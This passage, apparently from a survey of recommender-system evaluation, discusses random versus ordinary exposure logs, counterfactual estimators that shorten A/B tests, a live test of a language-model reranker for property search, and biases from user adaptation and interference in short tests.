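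KuaiRand allows a direct comparison between ordinary and random exposure. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, capped at 1, was 0.336 in normal serving and 0.133 in random insertions. An analyst who used the ordinary log to predict how much random users would watch these videos would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.5.

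The order of the categories was more stable. The rank correlation between the two logs across 38 video categories was 0.78, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. Differences in how often particular videos appeared in each log accounted for about 27% of the gap in category averages. The rest remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the same videos, perhaps because the ordinary ranker showed them in better positions or to people more likely to enjoy them.

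A small amount of random data can help correct the ordinary averages. Zhang and colleagues measured each category's gap between the two logs over nine days, then subtracted it from the ordinary averages for the following eight days. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025, while subtracting one common gap from every category reduced it only to 0.053. The test covered one app over a short period and included only users who appeared in both logs. The corrected figures are also category averages under random exposure, so they don't measure the value of a ranker that chooses particular videos for particular people.

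### Using overlap to shorten a live test

An ordinary A/B test compares the average reward in two groups of users. If the two rankers would show the same item on a given visit, the user's response adds noise to the comparison but no information about which ranker is better. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen removes this noise by treating the whole test as one log. If a share $p$ of traffic gets policy $\pi$ and the rest gets $\pi'$, each reward has the weight

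$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)}{p\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a\mid x)}$$

Subtracting a suitable constant from each reward, then averaging the weighted results, estimates the difference in value between the two policies. An item's weight is zero when both policies give it the same probability. Jeunen proves that this estimate's variance is never higher than the ordinary comparison's, and that it is usually lower if the policies overlap.

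Suppose two deterministic rankers agree on 90% of visits and both have click rates of about 0.1. With traffic split equally, an ordinary test needs 360,000 visits in total to estimate the difference in click rate with a standard error of 0.001. The new method needs only 36,000 because it effectively compares the rankers only on visits where they disagree. The platform must know what both rankers would have shown on every visit. It can find this out later by replaying the stored requests.

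Jeunen also shows that splitting traffic equally isn't always best. In a simulation with one cautious policy and one that explored widely, sending 81% of traffic to the exploratory policy reduced the variance by 18%. For ranked lists, a simple version of the method was noisier than an ordinary test when the rankings differed greatly, but subtracting a separate constant for each slot fixed the problem. All the evidence comes from simulations.

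Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, study how to choose the better of two algorithms. In one experiment with similar algorithms, an ordinary A/B test chose the worse one in 27% of trials, while IPS using only one algorithm's log did so in 9%. Each IPS estimate was less precise, but both came from the same records, so part of their error cancelled in the comparison.

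Konishi and colleagues get this benefit in an A/B test by defining a third policy halfway between the two being tested. They use shared records to estimate the difference between each tested policy and the third one, then add the two differences. On data built from real video logs, this method matched the error rate of existing methods with half as many test records. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) develops a related family of estimators, which become the ordinary comparison of averages when the policies have no useful overlap.

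These methods assume that a response depends only on the current visit. If a new ranker has made people visit less often or changed their tastes, the two groups may respond differently even to the same item. Giving zero weight to visits where both groups see the same item would then discard part of the effect.

### When only a live test will do

A platform needs a live test when the log lacks support for the recommendations on which the launch decision depends, or when the new ranker would change users' histories. A language-model reranker also needs one because of the time it takes to answer. The old log only records how users responded to pages that loaded at the old speed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many would give up waiting for a slower page.

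*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) reports a live test of a reranker for the property-search assistant at QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. The language model scores each retrieved property separately, and the assistant shows the top five. The test ran between 7 April and 8 May 2026 and covered more than 200,000 recommendation requests. Half the users were assigned to the new order and half to the old.

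The click-through rate rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, both statistically significant. Responses took 4.2 seconds longer on average, and inference costs rose by about 7%. Users in the test experienced the delay, so the increases already account for any clicks lost because of it. The comparison did not require propensities, a reward model or assumptions about how people read a page.

Offline results had also favored the new order. The deployed version's NDCG@5 was 0.865, compared with 0.770 for the old order, using relevance labels from a language model. In a separate check of 3,944 real requests, a language-model judge preferred the new order 95% of the time. QuintoAndar could not have used either figure to predict a 5% increase in clicks rather than 1% or 20%.

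The live result applies only to the system that users saw. The best version in the offline tests, which scored an NDCG@5 of 0.889, also gave the model a written profile of each user. It was not ready for the live test, so whether it would increase clicks further is unknown. The test also can't separate the benefit of the new order from the harm of the delay. That would require another group that received the old order with a 4.2-second delay.

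### What a short test misses

Users of an assistant may change what they ask for as they learn what it can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a better model look worse. Two models each succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model's answers to routine requests are also more impressive, so more of its users try something difficult next. Over two rounds, the new model succeeds 81% of the time and the old one 87%.

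A comparison on the same set of requests would favour the new model, while an A/B test of success rates would favour the old one. Both measurements are correct, but the A/B result also reflects the change in what people ask. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate for each type alongside the overall result. Li also proves that the two comparisons must agree if the new model's advantage on the same set of requests is large enough relative to the change in the mix and how much its success rate varies between types of request.

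Slow learning can have the opposite effect. People who have found that an assistant handles complicated requests badly may not try one again for months, so a four-week test could miss most of the improvement. Early enthusiasm for a new feature can instead make its benefit look too large. Platforms often discard the first days of a test for this reason, but Li points out that this gives more weight to the period when the two groups' requests have diverged furthest.

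In a housing market, the two groups can also affect each other. If the new ranker helps its users book the most attractive flats first, users in the other group find fewer of them, and the measured difference is larger than the gain from giving everyone the new ranker. Running the test longer doesn't fix this. The platform could instead assign each city to one ranker, which keeps most competing users in the same group but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.
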